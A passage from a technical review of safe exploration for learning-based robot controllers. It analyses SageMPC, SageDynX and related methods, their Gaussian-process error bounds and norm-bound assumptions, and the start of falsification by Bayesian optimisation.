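At each measured state the gap is at least ε, and it is at most 2βσ. Let σᵢ be the GP's standard deviation at the i-th measured state just before the measurement. Since β never decreases, squaring and adding up gives

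nε² ≤ 4β_n² (σ₁² + … + σ_n²).

Each measurement yields ½ ln(1 + σᵢ²/λ²) units of information, where λ² is again the noise variance. The standard deviation is at most 1 because the kernel is at most 1, and over this range

σᵢ² ≤ ln(1 + σᵢ²/λ²) / ln(1 + 1/λ²).

The two sides are equal at σᵢ = 0 and σᵢ = 1, and in between the logarithm is larger.

Finally, the information from n measurements cannot exceed the information capacity γ_n. Putting these inequalities together gives

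n / (β_n² γ_n) ≤ C/ε², where C = 8 / ln(1 + 1/λ²).

(Prajapat and colleagues write β_n for what is β_n² here.) They assume that β_n²γ_n grows more slowly than n, which is true for the squared exponential kernel on a bounded region. The left side then grows without bound as n increases, so the inequality can hold for only finitely many measurements.

Halving ε makes the right side four times as large, and the permitted number of measurements grows by more than that because β_n²γ_n also grows with n. For example, suppose q is a straight line through zero, with inputs z between −1 and 1 and the kernel k(z, z′) = zz′. The information capacity is then exactly ½ ln(1 + n/λ²). The table compares the bound with the number of measurements a robot needs if it always measures at z = 1, assuming that point is safe. It uses λ = 0.1, B = 1 and δ = 0.05, and β includes the factor √2 that its underlying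 theorem requires.

| Accuracy ε | Bound on the number of measurements | Enough if all are at z = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | about 45,000 | 107 |
| 0.05 | about 209,000 | 454 |

The bound proves that exploration ends, but it would be a poor estimate of how long a real robot needs, because it must hold even if the robot always picks the least informative state that qualifies. The inequality for σᵢ² is also loose when the standard deviation is small. With λ = 0.1, its right side is then almost 22 times its left side.

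### Why the robot has then explored enough

When the algorithm stops, the gap is below ε at every state that the robot can reach and return from without leaving the pessimistic set. These states form the certified region. Prajapat and colleagues prove that this region contains every state the robot could reach and return from within time T on a trajectory where q is always at least ε.

The proof is by contradiction. If such a state were outside the certified region, its trajectory would have to leave the region somewhere. The exit point is on the boundary of the pessimistic set, so l = 0 there. Both q and u are at least ε at that point, so the gap is also at least ε. Since the robot can reach the point and return, the point qualifies for measurement, and the algorithm would not have stopped.

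The margin ε can greatly affect how much the robot explores. If the only way into a valley is through a pass where q drops to 0.05, a robot with ε = 0.1 may never cross the pass and so may leave the whole valley unexplored. With ε = 0.05, the guarantee covers the pass, and also the valley if the round trip fits within the time T.

The step from "the certified region ends" to "l = 0" requires a system that can go right up to the edge of the pessimistic set and come back. Prajapat and colleagues give the counterexample of a pendulum that can rotate in only one direction. It cannot approach an unknown obstacle ahead to take a measurement, because it cannot turn back. They exclude such systems by assumption. Systems that can reach any state near their current trajectory by slightly changing their inputs satisfy the assumption, at least if the inputs have no limits. Prajapat and colleagues include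 cars, wheeled robots and drones in this group. For systems with input limits, they suggest treating the input as part of the state.

The proof uses the gap only at the edge of the certified region, so measurements deep inside it are unnecessary. One variant of SageMPC uses this when the engineer knows a Lipschitz constant of q. If the constant is 1 and l is 0.5 at some state, every state within 0.5 of that state is also safe. The variant adds such states to the pessimistic set and measures only where l itself is still zero or negative.

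### Exploring towards a goal

A robot that has to reach a goal does not need to explore everything. SageMPC therefore compares two destinations. One is the best resting point the robot can reach and return from within the pessimistic set, and the other is the best one in the optimistic set, with a margin of ε. If the pessimistic destination is at least as good, the robot drives there and stops exploring. Otherwise it takes its next measurement at a qualifying state close to the optimistic destination.

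The optimistic destination keeps the robot from stopping too early. A robot that planned using only the pessimistic set might drive up to an obstacle and stay there, because every other certified state is farther from the goal. The optimistic set contains a path around the obstacle until measurements rule it out.

SageMPC also saves time by replanning from the robot's current state after each measurement. It keeps the trajectory back to the safe set as a backup, as SafeMPC does. If no qualifying state is within range, the robot returns to the safe set and plans from there, although Prajapat and colleagues say this rarely happens in practice. The planning problem stays feasible after every update because the bounds never loosen and the old return trajectory remains in the pessimistic set.

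The bound on the number of measurements still holds with these changes, so the robot reaches its final destination in finite time, and the extra cost on the way is finite. Averaged over a running time τ, this extra cost falls at least as fast as 1/τ.

### A simulated unicycle and a simulated car

The simulated unicycle can accelerate and turn, and the unknown constraint depends only on its position. Prajapat and colleagues tested two tasks, exploring the whole domain and reaching a goal. For each task, they generated ten random environments and did four runs in each, for 40 runs per task. They compared the basic algorithm, which returns to the safe set after every measurement, with SageMPC and with the variant that uses a Lipschitz constant.

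All three explored as much as they safely could, or reached the best safe position, without violating the constraint. SageMPC was faster than the basic algorithm, and the Lipschitz variant was faster still. Its advantage was smaller in the goal task, where the robot mostly measures near the edge of the certified region anyway. This variant was given the true Lipschitz constant, which an engineer would normally have to estimate.

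The car has a wider turning circle than the unicycle, so its controller has to plan curved paths. Its safe set includes all states in which the car stands still at a position that is safe with a small margin, so the set grows during the run. A return trajectory therefore only has to bring the car to a stop, and a plan of 25 steps was enough, compared with 80 for the unicycle. In a cluttered environment, the car reached its goal. In a second environment, it had to explore almost the whole domain to get past a large obstacle. In a third, the goal was unsafe, and the car settled at the best position it could safely reach. It never violated the constraint. The longest optimisation took 259 milliseconds, in the environment with the large obstacle, where the car took 146 measurements.

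These results are weaker evidence for the safety guarantee than they seem. The simulations fixed β at √3 instead of using the value from the theorem. They also drew the constraint functions at random from a GP, which suits a method that models the constraint with a GP. A real constraint can change much more abruptly, for example at the edge of a cliff.

### Learning unknown dynamics: informative either way

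SageMPC can drive to exactly the state it wants to measure because it has an exact model of the dynamics. A controller that has to learn the dynamics cannot do this. Prajapat, Köhler and colleagues (2025), in *Safe and Near-Optimal Control with Online Dynamics Learning*, extend the guarantee to this case. Their system follows

x(t+1) = f(x(t), u(t)) + η(t),

where the function f is entirely unknown and the noise η never exceeds a known limit. The constraints on states and inputs are known. The system runs continuously, and nobody resets it.

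A GP again provides bounds, this time for each component of f. Any function within all the bounds so far counts as a possible model. The algorithm never discards a bound, so new data can rule out possible models but never add them. A plan that was safe for all the earlier models therefore remains valid after an update, whereas in SafeMPC an update could make the planning problem infeasible.

"Pessimistic" and "optimistic" now describe policies, which here are feedback plans for a fixed number of steps. A pessimistic policy satisfies all constraints and ends in the safe set for every possible model and all permitted noise. An optimistic policy does so for at least one model, with a margin of ε.

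In each round, the controller searches for a pessimistic policy that at least one model predicts will reach an informative state, and runs it on the real system. If the system passes close to that state, the controller gets a measurement from a region of high uncertainty. Otherwise, the system must have departed from the predicted path. This can only happen where the bounds were far enough apart to allow it, so the measurements from that part of the path are informative.

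Suppose a car plans a turn that is safe for any amount of grip its models allow. The model with the most grip predicts that the car will stay close to the inside of the bend, where it has no data. The car either does so and collects the missing data, or drifts wide, and the measurements then show that it has less grip than this model assumed.

To turn this into a proof, Prajapat and colleagues use two thresholds. The predicted state must have a gap of at least ε_d between its bounds, and the proof shows that the system then visits at least one state with a gap of at least ε_c. The thresholds are related by

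ε_d = ε_c + L_w (ε_c + η̄)(1 + a + a² + … + a^(H−1)), where a = L + L_w.

H is the number of steps in the policy, and η̄ is the largest possible noise. L is the Lipschitz constant of the dynamics under the policy, and L_w is the Lipschitz constant of the gap. If every state the system visited had a gap below ε_c, its path could deviate from the prediction by at most (ε_c + η̄) times the sum in the formula. The gap at the predicted state would then be less than ε_d, which contradicts how the controller chose the policy.

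### What the finite-time guarantee covers

Every round thus yields at least one informative measurement, and the argument from SageMPC applies again. The number n of rounds satisfies

n / (β_n² γ_n) ≤ C/ε_c², where C = 8H / ln(1 + H/λ²).

Here γ_n is the information capacity of all the measurements that n rounds can produce, up to H per round. Exploration therefore takes at most nH time steps, though the system may need a few extra steps to move to the right starting point within the safe set. With probability at least 1 − δ, the system is safe throughout. At the end, the pessimistic policies include every policy that is safe for the true system with a margin of ε and is connected to those already known to be safe.

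"Connected" means that the policy can be changed gradually into a known safe one while every policy in between is also safe. For example, a car approaching a ditch can stop in time at low speed and would jump across at very high speed, but it would fall in at any speed in between. A controller that increases the speed gradually can never discover that the jump is possible, because it would first have to try unsafe speeds. The guarantee does not cover such policies, and no method that runs only safe policies could be guaranteed to find them.

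With noise, the margin ε has a lower limit proportional to η̄. Even without noise, ε is much larger than ε_c. Suppose that deviations grow by at most 10% per step (L = 1.1), that L_w is 0.1, and that the policy's inputs change no faster than the state. The paper's formulas then require ε to be about 52 times ε_c for a 5-step policy and about 14,700 times ε_c for a 20-step policy. To guarantee ε = 0.1, the controller would have to reduce ε_c to about 0.002 for the 5-step policy and 0.000007 for the 20-step policy, a change that increases 1/ε_c² by a factor of about 80,000. Prajapat and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis depends exponentially on the horizon when L is greater than 1. A longer horizon lets the system travel farther from its safe set, as with SafeMPC, but makes this guarantee much harder to achieve.

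### Stopping when the performance is good enough

Learning the dynamics everywhere is usually unnecessary for a particular task. SageDynX, the full algorithm, therefore maximises a reward and stops exploring once more data could not improve the result by much. To decide this, it solves two problems:

- The optimistic problem finds the highest total reward that any optimistic policy could earn under any possible model.
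- The pessimistic problem finds the policy with the highest guaranteed reward. It subtracts from the predicted reward the largest loss that errors in the model could cause.

Suppose the tolerance is 5, the optimistic value is 100 and the guaranteed value is 80. A much better policy might exist, so the controller keeps exploring. If new data change the values to 92 and 89, it stops, because no policy covered by the guarantee can achieve more than 92, which is within 5 of the guaranteed value.

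While exploring, SageDynX chooses informative policies that also suit the task, for example ones that stay close to the optimistic trajectory. Like SageMPC, it replans as soon as it has an informative measurement and keeps a way back to the safe set available. It uses the optimistic and pessimistic problems only to decide when to stop, so it does not have to solve them at every step.

Prajapat and colleagues prove that the final policy earns at most Kε less than the best policy that is safe with a margin of ε and connected to the known safe ones. K depends on the horizon and the Lipschitz constants. The proof assumes that the dynamics inside the safe set are already known to within ε_c, and that the controller can steer the system between any two points in it. The result covers only the reward over a fixed number of steps, so it may undervalue a policy that earns less now to earn more reward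 much later.

### How close the method is to the best possible

To see whether another algorithm could manage with far fewer measurements, Prajapat and colleagues derive a lower bound on the number needed by any algorithm with a comparable performance guarantee. They consider a special case in which the next state depends only on the input and the reward is the state itself. Finding the best policy then means finding the maximum of an unknown function from noisy measurements, a problem with a known lower bound.

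For the squared exponential kernel and a state with m components, the necessary number of measurements is at least of the order of

(λ²/ε²) (ln(B/ε))^(m/2).

The upper bound for SageDynX is of the order of

(1/ε²) (ln(1/ε))^(2m).

Both bounds contain 1/ε² and differ mainly in the exponent of the logarithm. Prajapat and colleagues describe their exploration strategy as close to optimal for such kernels, but the difference is large in practice. For a car with four state components, ε = 0.01 and B = 1, the logarithmic term is about 21 in the lower bound and about 202,000 in the upper bound. For the Matérn kernel, which allows rougher functions, Prajapat and colleagues find a larger gap between the bounds.

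The formulas also describe what happens as ε approaches zero, but with noise the guarantee generally stops applying before then, at the lower limit that depends on η̄. The comparison is therefore good evidence that no algorithm can avoid the factor 1/ε² in a noisy system, but it is little help in judging how efficient SageDynX is at the accuracies a user would choose.

### Racing and drone simulations

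The main experiments used a simulated racing car with four state components and a simulated drone with six. The car had to follow a reference path without leaving the track. The drone had to follow a heart-shaped path despite aerodynamic disturbances. Prajapat and colleagues measured how far each system was from where an ideal controller that knows the true dynamics would have taken it. They call the sum of these distances over time the cumulative regret.

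Two experiments, one with a drone and one with a car, compared SageDynX with a controller that never learns and a two-stage controller that explores before performing the task. The exploration stage took 500 steps for the drone and 1,000 for the car. Over ten random seeds, SageDynX had about a tenth of the regret of the other two controllers in both experiments. It first deviated from the ideal path to collect data, then came close to that path. Computing one sequence of inputs for the car took 32 milliseconds on average, which is fast enough for real-time use.

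The two-stage controller is a weak baseline because it explores without regard to the task, so it is bound to accumulate large regret before its second stage begins. The experiments show that exploration directed at the task leads to much less regret, but they do not compare SageDynX with another controller that learns while it performs the task, such as SafeMPC with its performance trajectory.

The tested controller also differs from the one in the proofs. It replaces the set of all possible models with a finite number of samples from the GP, an approach that Prajapat, Lahr and colleagues had used to avoid overly wide tubes. The guarantee then holds only if the constraints include an extra margin, which Prajapat and colleagues left out. They instead adjusted the number of samples until the reachable set seemed accurate enough. They also planned fixed inputs without feedback.

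In a third experiment, with a pendulum, the GP started with 27 measurements on a grid that spanned all permitted angles, velocities and inputs, rather than with data from a small safe set. SageDynX had much lower regret than the controller that does not learn, but its initial data already covered the region it was supposed to explore.

### A simpler method that checks one step ahead

SageDynX has to plan over many steps for many possible models. *Safe Exploration for Nonlinear Processes Using Online Gaussian Process Learning* (Tonini, Rastegarpour and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method that needs much less computation. It assumes that the engineer knows a linear model of the system near its operating point and a linear controller that stabilises this model. A GP learns the rest of the dynamics, which may depend on the state but not on the input.

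The method checks safety with a Lyapunov function V, the measure of distance from the target that Berkenkamp also used to find safe sets. At each step, V must fall at a required rate for any GP error within its bounds. Of the inputs that meet this condition, the controller chooses the one closest to the linear controller's input. This is a small convex optimisation problem and does not require predicting a tube.

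Suppose a system has one state, x, which changes at the rate u + g(x), and let V = x². At x = 0.5, V changes at the rate u + g. Suppose also that V must fall at a rate of at least 0.4V = 0.1, that the GP predicts g = 0.1 and that the error bound is 0.2. The input u must then be at most −0.1 − 0.1 − 0.2 = −0.4. If the motor can only supply inputs between −0.3 and 0.3, x = 0.5 is not certified as safe. Once new data have reduced the error bound to 0.05, an input of −0.25 is sufficient, so the certified region includes x = 0.5.

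Checking a single step avoids the rapid growth of error bounds over a long plan, but it also restricts where the system can go. The method of Tonini and colleagues treats a state as unsafe if the distance to the target must first increase from there. SafeMPC and SageDynX can visit such a state as long as the whole plan leads back to the safe set.

Its theorem covers only safety and does not bound how long exploration takes or how much the controller learns. The safety guarantee also has two gaps. First, the optimisation can relax the condition on V at a penalty so that a solution always exists, but the theorem does not apply when the condition is relaxed. Second, a decreasing V only keeps the state in the region where V is no larger than before. The GP may be so uncertain at some state in this region that no permitted input satisfies the condition, and the sketched proof does not rule this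 out.

To encourage exploration, Tonini and colleagues add a reward for uncertainty to the cost function. But this reward depends on the GP's standard deviation at the current state, which the input cannot change, so it does not affect which input the controller chooses. In the simulations, exploration comes from the choice of target states, which takes uncertainty into account.

The method was tested on a simulated system with two state components and a quadratic unknown part. Over twelve rounds, the number of measurements rose from 100 to 3,400, the GP's typical error fell from 1.11 to 0.03, and the certified region grew by 28%. No trajectory violated a constraint.

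However, the error bounds were often wrong in the first three rounds, when intervals that should have contained 95% of the test values contained only 37%. The controller used a slightly wider interval, with β = 2.54 instead of 1.96, but this can hardly have made up the difference. The guarantee requires correct bounds, so it cannot explain the clean safety record in these rounds. In a separate comparison of kernels, the squared exponential kernel's 95% intervals also contained too few of the test values, only 34%, while those of a quadratic kernel, which matches the true function, contained 100%.

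The other test was a simulation of three connected water tanks, whose levels had to stay between 45% and 87%. Without the safety check, the level in one tank briefly fell to 44.8%. With the check, no level left the allowed range in about 2,000 seconds, but this was a mild test because the earlier violation was only 0.2 percentage points. An exact GP with 200 measurements took over a minute per prediction, far too long for a controller that acts every second. A sparse GP, which summarises the data with a few representative points, took about 0.03 seconds. For one of the tanks, the sparse GP's 95% intervals contained only about 83% of the test values. Tonini and colleagues recommend correcting the GP's variance or increasing β before relying on such intervals for safety.

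## What the guarantees assume, and what happens when an assumption is wrong

In the one-state example for SafeMPC, the model error was assumed to be at most 0.05 per step. The tube had a radius of 0.131 after four steps, so a plan could put its centre at 0.169 and still end inside the safe set, whose limit is 0.3. If the engineer has misjudged the error and it can actually reach 0.10, the radius should be 0.263, and the state could end up at 0.431.

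The state can leave the safe set without a rare combination of errors. If the model is wrong by 0.10 in the same direction at every step, the state ends at 0.356, where nobody has shown that the backup controller works. A constant error of up to 0.07 would do no harm, because the tube also allows for changes in g between neighbouring states. The controller cannot detect that the bound is wrong while planning, because it checks the plan against that same bound.

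A mistake of this size is quite possible. In the first GP example, the theory required a β of about 4.55, so the usual β = 2 made the confidence intervals less than half as wide as necessary.

### The kernel and the norm bound B

The engineer supplies both the kernel and B. Data can show that B is too small but not that it is large enough. Suppose two points have a kernel value of 0.8 and noise-free measurements there give −0.5 and 0.5. A function with norm B can change by at most 0.63B between them, so B must be at least 1.58. But the measurements would be the same if g had a narrow spike between the two points and a norm of 100.

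B would therefore have to come from prior knowledge. In 2021, Fiedler and colleagues still hoped that engineers could translate what they know about a system into a norm bound, but left the method to future work. In *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2024), Fiedler, Menn and colleagues reviewed the known formulas for the norm and found none that made this translation possible. For many kernels, for example, the norm measures a kind of energy that gives extra weight to high frequencies. This gives engineers an idea of which functions have a large norm, but an engineer who knows a motor's friction to within 10% still cannot calculate B from it. *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (2025) reaches the same conclusion for control engineering.

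Choosing a very large B does not solve the problem, because β is always larger than B, and a larger β widens the tube. In the four-step example, where σ was 0.025, raising β from 2 to 5 would give the tube a radius of 0.328 after four steps. The tube would then not fit inside the safe set, so no four-step plan would exist.

If the noise has a known limit, a different kind of error bound widens less when B is set cautiously high. *Robust Uncertainty Bounds in Reproducing Kernel Hilbert Spaces* (2021) computes optimal bounds by convex optimisation and compares them with GP bounds. In one test with measurements on a grid, doubling B increased the average width of the GP bounds from 1,090 to 2,158, but that of the optimal bounds only from 20.3 to 24.4. The user still has to choose both B and the noise limit, and doubling the noise limit alone increased the average width of the optimal bounds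 from 20.3 to 36.4.

### What happens when researchers set β by hand

The best evidence on hand-set factors comes from SafeOpt, an algorithm that tunes a controller by trying parameter values on the real system. SafeOpt models the controller's score with a GP and tries only values whose score should stay above a safety threshold. Its error bounds have the same form as SafeMPC's. Fiedler and colleagues found published versions that set the factor, β, to 2, 3 or 4, and knew of none that used the theoretical value.

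The first experiment tested only the error bounds. It used 100 random functions on the interval from −2 to 2, each with a norm of 10, and 10,000 data sets of 100 noisy measurements for each function. The GP had the correct kernel. With β = 2, the bounds failed somewhere on the interval for an average of 2,727 of the 10,000 data sets per function.

The standard deviation of this number was 3,882, so the failure rate must have differed greatly between functions. This is probably because all measurements were taken between 0 and 1. Far from the data, the GP's interval is ±2 around zero, while a function of norm 10 can reach 10. Most failures therefore probably happened in unmeasured regions, which a controller has to explore.

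They then ran SafeOpt 10,000 times on one such function, starting from random safe points. They chose δ = 0.01 for the theoretical β, so at most about 1% of runs should have been unsafe.

| Error bound | Runs with an unsafe trial |
|---|---|
| β = 2 | 2,862 (28.6%) |
| Theoretical β with B = 2.5 instead of 10 | 1,338 (13.4%) |
| Theoretical β with the true norm | 0 |

These runs show that, even with the correct formula, a wrong B can make SafeOpt fail far more often than δ allows. The percentages do not estimate how often SafeOpt fails in practice, because all the runs used the same function. SafeMPC relies on the same kind of inequality, but its ellipsoids are wider than necessary, which may have helped it complete 48 cart-pole rollouts without failure at β = 2.

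Fiedler and colleagues (2021) reduced the theoretical β by computing it from the measurements instead of the information capacity. They tested the result on 50 functions with 10,000 data sets each. For the squared exponential kernel, β was between 4.2 and 4.9 for values of δ from 0.1 to 0.0001, and the bounds never failed.

However, the 2024 paper restates this formula with the noise term divided by the noise standard deviation that the GP assumes. If the GP in the test assumed the true value of 0.5, the noise term at least doubles and β rises above 6. The lack of failures is still encouraging, but the tested values were smaller than the restated formula requires.

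The 2021 paper also used the computed bounds in the tube-based MPC of Soloperto and colleagues. The test system was a simulated mass on a spring with an unknown friction term, which a GP learned from 100 measurements. The learned bounds left the controller much more room than the original error set, with a guarantee that holds with probability at least 99.9%. Here too, the researchers knew B because they had generated the friction term themselves.

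### When the kernel is wrong

A norm bound applies only to a specific kernel with a specific length scale. Engineers usually fit the length scale to the data, and the theorems do not cover this step.

Choosing too short a length scale is safer than choosing one that is too long, because the functions that belong to a long length scale also belong to every shorter one. However, a function's norm can increase when the length scale gets shorter, so the norm bound B may have to increase too. Fiedler and colleagues' conclusion that the error bound holds without any change is therefore not quite right. If the true length scale is 0.5 and the GP uses 0.2, B may have to be larger by a factor of up to √(0.5/0.2) = 1.58 for a function of one variable, and up to 3.95 for a function of three variables, such as a pendulum's angle, velocity and torque.

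Too long a length scale is more dangerous, because it makes the GP overconfident between measurements. Fiedler and colleagues generated 50 functions with a length scale of 0.2 and gave the GP a length scale of 0.5. The bounds failed more often than permitted for 6 of the 50 functions at δ = 0.01, and for 13 at δ = 0.0001. When they generated the functions in the more usual way, as sums of kernel functions, they found no such cases. Whether the bounds pass a test on random functions may therefore depend more on how researchers generated the functions than on how reliable the bounds are.

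They also derived a bound that allows for a wrong kernel if its values differ from the true kernel's by at most a known amount. This bound contained every function in every repetition, but its average width was about 95. The functions had a norm of 2, so their values always lay between −2 and 2, and a bound this wide was useless for control.

Schoellig and colleagues give the example of a car on hilly ground whose height follows a cosine curve, with no measurements along one stretch. With unsuitable kernel settings, the GP predicts the wrong height there and underestimates its uncertainty. No data contradict the prediction until the car reaches that stretch.

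### Estimating B from data

Some recent algorithms try to estimate the norm. *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues, 2025), which followed *PACSBO* (2024), presents a method with a proof of safety. The method generates many random functions that fit the measurements, calculates the norm of each, and takes one of the largest norms as B. As measurements accumulate, the random functions become more alike and the estimate becomes tighter.

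The number of random functions determines how reliable the estimate is. By the theorem, 130 functions are enough for B to be large enough with 95% probability, at 99% confidence. The usual 1 − δ is then multiplied by this 95%.

But the theorem assumes that the norm of the true function comes from the same probability distribution as the norms of the random functions. The researchers set that distribution by choosing how many kernel bumps to add up and how large the random weights may be. Larger weights lead to a larger B. A real friction curve did not come from this procedure, and the data cannot show that its norm is typical of the random ones. The engineer therefore still assumes something about the size of the norm, though less directly.

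Tokmak and colleagues report better safety and performance than existing methods on simulated robots and a real inverted pendulum. These results are evidence that an estimate can work better than a guess, but they do not show whether the assumption holds for other systems.

*Bayesian Optimization with Formal Safety Guarantees via Online Conformal Prediction* (2023) points out that SafeOpt needs B and a correct kernel because it aims for zero violations. The paper's method instead lets the user set a target violation rate. That may be acceptable if a violation only means a poor test result, but not if it means a crash.

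### Lipschitz constants

A Lipschitz constant is easier to interpret than B. An engineer may know from physics that an extra newton of force changes a speed by no more than a certain amount. Estimating the constant from data has the same weakness as estimating B from data. The slope between two measured points shows that the constant is at least that large, but the function may be steeper elsewhere. Fiedler and colleagues add that estimating the constant requires trying new inputs, which already have to be safe.

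They propose an algorithm called LoSBO whose safety depends only on a Lipschitz constant L and a limit E on the measurement noise. If an input gave the measurement y, LoSBO treats another input at distance d as safe when

y − E − L d ≥ safety threshold.

If the threshold is 0, y = 0.8, E = 0.1 and L = 2, then all inputs within a distance of 0.35 are safe. The GP is used only to choose which of the safe inputs to try, so β can take any value without affecting safety, as with the oracle in LBMPC. However, there is no proof that LoSBO explores enough.

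LoSBO is the most convincing answer to the problem of B when engineers can justify a slope limit, but it does not protect against a wrong limit. If the true constant in the example is 4, the score at a distance of 0.35 could be as low as 0.7 − 1.4 = −0.7.

SafeMPC does not benefit directly, because it needs both kinds of constant. Its 2019 variant avoids the Lipschitz constant of g but still depends on β and therefore on B. An engineer can derive a Lipschitz constant from B and the kernel, but then a mistake in B makes both constants wrong.

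### The backup controller and the safe set

Most of the methods start from a safe set that an engineer designed with the approximate model h. Berkenkamp and colleagues show how to enlarge such a set using data. As in Berkenkamp's thesis, a Lyapunov function v must decrease at every step throughout the new set. For a mechanical system, the energy is often a good candidate for v.

The true next state is unknown, so the algorithm calculates the largest value that v could take there, given the GP's error bounds. It checks this on a grid of states, with a margin for the states in between:

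largest possible v(next state) < v(x) − L_Δ τ.

Here τ is the largest distance from any state to the nearest grid point, and L_Δ is a constant that depends on the Lipschitz constants of v, the dynamics and the controller.

For example, suppose the controller halves the state of the one-state system, apart from the effect of the unknown g, and v is the distance |x| from the target (strictly, v should also be smooth at the target). With the Lipschitz constants of the earlier example, L_Δ is 2.8, so a grid with τ = 0.01 requires a margin of 0.028. At x = 0.8, the predicted next state is 0.4, so the error bound on g must be below 0.8 − 0.4 − 0.028 = 0.372. If the bound is 0.45, the safe set has to end before 0.8. If new measurements from inside the set reduce the bound to 0.3, the state 0.8 passes the test and the set can grow.

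The algorithm repeatedly chooses the controller with the largest certified region, measures where the GP is uncertain inside that region, and updates the GP. In a simulation, it trained a neural network to balance a pendulum, and the pendulum never fell. Finding the best controller is intractable in general, so the practical version uses an approximation.

Very close to the target, v has little room to fall, so even a small error bound makes the test fail. In the example, the bound at x = 0.1 would have to be below 0.022 for the test to pass. Berkenkamp and colleagues therefore assume that the engineer can supply an initial controller known to work in a small region.

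The larger safe set depends on the same β as the tube. If the bound of 0.3 at x = 0.8 should have been 0.6, the next state could be 1.0, which is farther from the target. If β is too small, the plan can miss the safe set, and the safe set itself can be unsafe.

### Random disturbances

The noise model covers measurement noise, which affects what the GP learns, and random disturbances, which affect the system itself. Engineers can estimate the typical size of either from repeated measurements, but rare events are much harder to check. A thousand measurements will probably not include a gust of wind that occurs once in 10,000 steps.

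SafeMPC assumes no random disturbances, and Prajapat and colleagues assume disturbances with a known bound. *Model Predictive Control with High-Probability Safety Guarantee for Nonlinear Stochastic Systems* (Liu, Ma and Chen, 2025) allows unbounded disturbances if they are sub-Gaussian with a known scale s. The controller runs a disturbance-free copy of the system alongside the real one and applies the same inputs to both. It shrinks the constraints by a radius r and requires the copy to satisfy the shrunken constraints. With probability at least 1 − δ, the real state stays within r of the copy's state throughout the run and so satisfies the original constraints.

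How large r has to be depends mainly on the Lipschitz constant L of the dynamics, which limits how much a deviation can grow per step. If L is at least 1, the radius at step t of a run with T steps is

r = s Lᵗ √(c (1 + L⁻² + … + L⁻²⁽ᵀ⁻¹⁾)),

where c depends on δ and the number of state components. If L is below 1, deviations fade and a different formula applies. The table shows the results for one state component, s = 0.01 and δ = 0.0001.

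| L | Radius at the end of 50 steps | Radius at the end of 5,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.065 | 0.074 |
| 1 | 0.34 | 3.4 |
| 1.1 | 13 | over 10²⁰⁰ |

The method therefore works well when a fixed feedback controller already reduces deviations, but when deviations grow, the constraints soon become impossible to satisfy. In the first row, raising the permitted failure probability from 0.0001 to 0.01 would reduce the 50-step radius only from 0.065 to 0.055.

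Liu and colleagues guarantee safety for the whole run, not just for each step separately, but the run must have a fixed length. They also assume that the controller knows the dynamics exactly. Their radius covers only random disturbances, so a controller with a learned model would need an additional margin for the model's errors.

### Measurements and computing time

The methods usually assume that the controller can measure the full state. With a good sensor, this is one of the easier assumptions to check, because an engineer can compare the readings with those of a more accurate instrument. If the state in the one-state example is known only to within 0.05, the four-step tube widens only slightly, from 0.131 to 0.145.

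Measurement noise has a less obvious effect on learning. The theory behind β allows for noise in the measured outputs of g but assumes that the states that produced them are known exactly. Each state measurement serves as the result of one transition and the starting point of the next, so an error in it affects two data points. The theorem, however, requires the noise in each data point to average zero, whatever the earlier noise was. Schoellig and colleagues describe systems with sensors for only some of the state components as particularly challenging, because the controller has to estimate the state and learn the model at the same time.

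An engineer can also measure computing time, ideally on the computer that will run the controller. Safety depends on the slowest computation, so an average, such as SageDynX's 32 milliseconds for the simulated car, is not enough. A car at 20 metres per second travels 0.64 metres in 32 milliseconds, so the plan should also start from where the car will be when the computation ends.

SafeMPC's stored plan also protects against the solver missing its deadline, as long as the controller accepts only new plans that satisfy the constraints. Softening the constraints, as in the UPSi tests, removes this protection because the solver may then return an unsafe plan.

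### What the probability 1 − δ covers

In SafeMPC, this probability refers only to the measurement noise. *Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints* (2016) points out that an adversary could choose the unknown function, as long as its norm does not exceed B. With δ = 0.01, if many people ran the method on the same system with fresh noise, at most about 1% would get data misleading enough to make the error bounds wrong. This 1% does not include the probability that B is too small, the kernel is unsuitable or the backup controller does not work.

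Wabersich and colleagues treat the system's unknown parameters as random, with a distribution that the engineer specifies. The probability in their guarantee covers uncertainty about both the parameters and the noise, but only if that distribution is right.

Suppose an engineer is 80% sure that all the assumptions hold and chooses δ = 0.01. The engineer can then be at least 0.8 × 0.99, or about 79%, confident that the system stays safe. The true probability may be higher, since a wrong assumption does not always lead to a violation. Reducing δ to 0.0001 widens the tube but raises this lower bound only to about 80%. If the engineer became 95% sure of the assumptions through better evidence, such as a search for failures in a simulator, the bound would rise to about 94% with the original δ.

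## Searching a simulator for failures with Bayesian optimisation

A safety proof depends on a norm bound, a kernel and the other assumptions above, whereas one simulated failure is enough to show that a controller can fail. Falsification is the search for such a failure. The engineer runs a finished controller in a simulator whose adjustable conditions are the numbers in the environment parameter e. For a robot, e might contain the floor's friction, the starting position and a sensor's error. A value of e for which the run violates the specification is a counterexample.

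The simplest search method is to try values of e at random. If one environment in 1,000 causes a failure, 500 random simulations have a 61% chance of finding no failures, and for some industrial models a single simulation takes hours. Random sampling also doesn't use near misses to choose which values to try next. A better search would, and this requires a measure of how close each run came to failing.

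### Turning a specification into a number

The robustness value is such a measure. It is positive if the run satisfies the specification and negative if the run violates it. For a basic requirement, the value is simply the margin. If a car must stay below 30 metres per second and drives at 27, the margin is 3. Signal temporal logic, the usual language for these specifications, combines margins by fixed rules:

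- "A and B" takes the smaller of the two values.
- "A or B" takes the larger.
- "Not A" reverses the sign.
- "Always A" takes the smallest value over the run.
- "Eventually A" takes the largest value over the run.

An example comes from Ghosh, Berkenkamp and colleagues (2018), in *Verifying Controllers Against Adversarial Examples with Bayesian Optimization*. A quadcopter must not fly higher than 3 metres when its battery is below 30%. "If A, then B" means "not A, or B", so with battery level b and height h, the value at each moment is the larger of b − 0.3 and 3 − h. Consider three moments of a flight:

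| Battery level b | Height h | b − 0.3 | 3 − h | Larger value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 5.0 | 0.10 | −2.0 | 0.10 |
| 0.28 | 2.6 | −0.02 | 0.4 | 0.40 |
| 0.25 | 3.4 | −0.05 | −0.4 | −0.05 |

The rule must hold at every moment, so the robustness value of the flight is the smallest entry in the last column, −0.05. Because this value is negative, the flight is a counterexample. Without the third moment, the value would have been 0.10. Falsification thus becomes a minimisation problem, in which we search for the e with the lowest robustness value and stop as soon as we find a negative one.

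### How Bayesian optimisation chooses the next simulation

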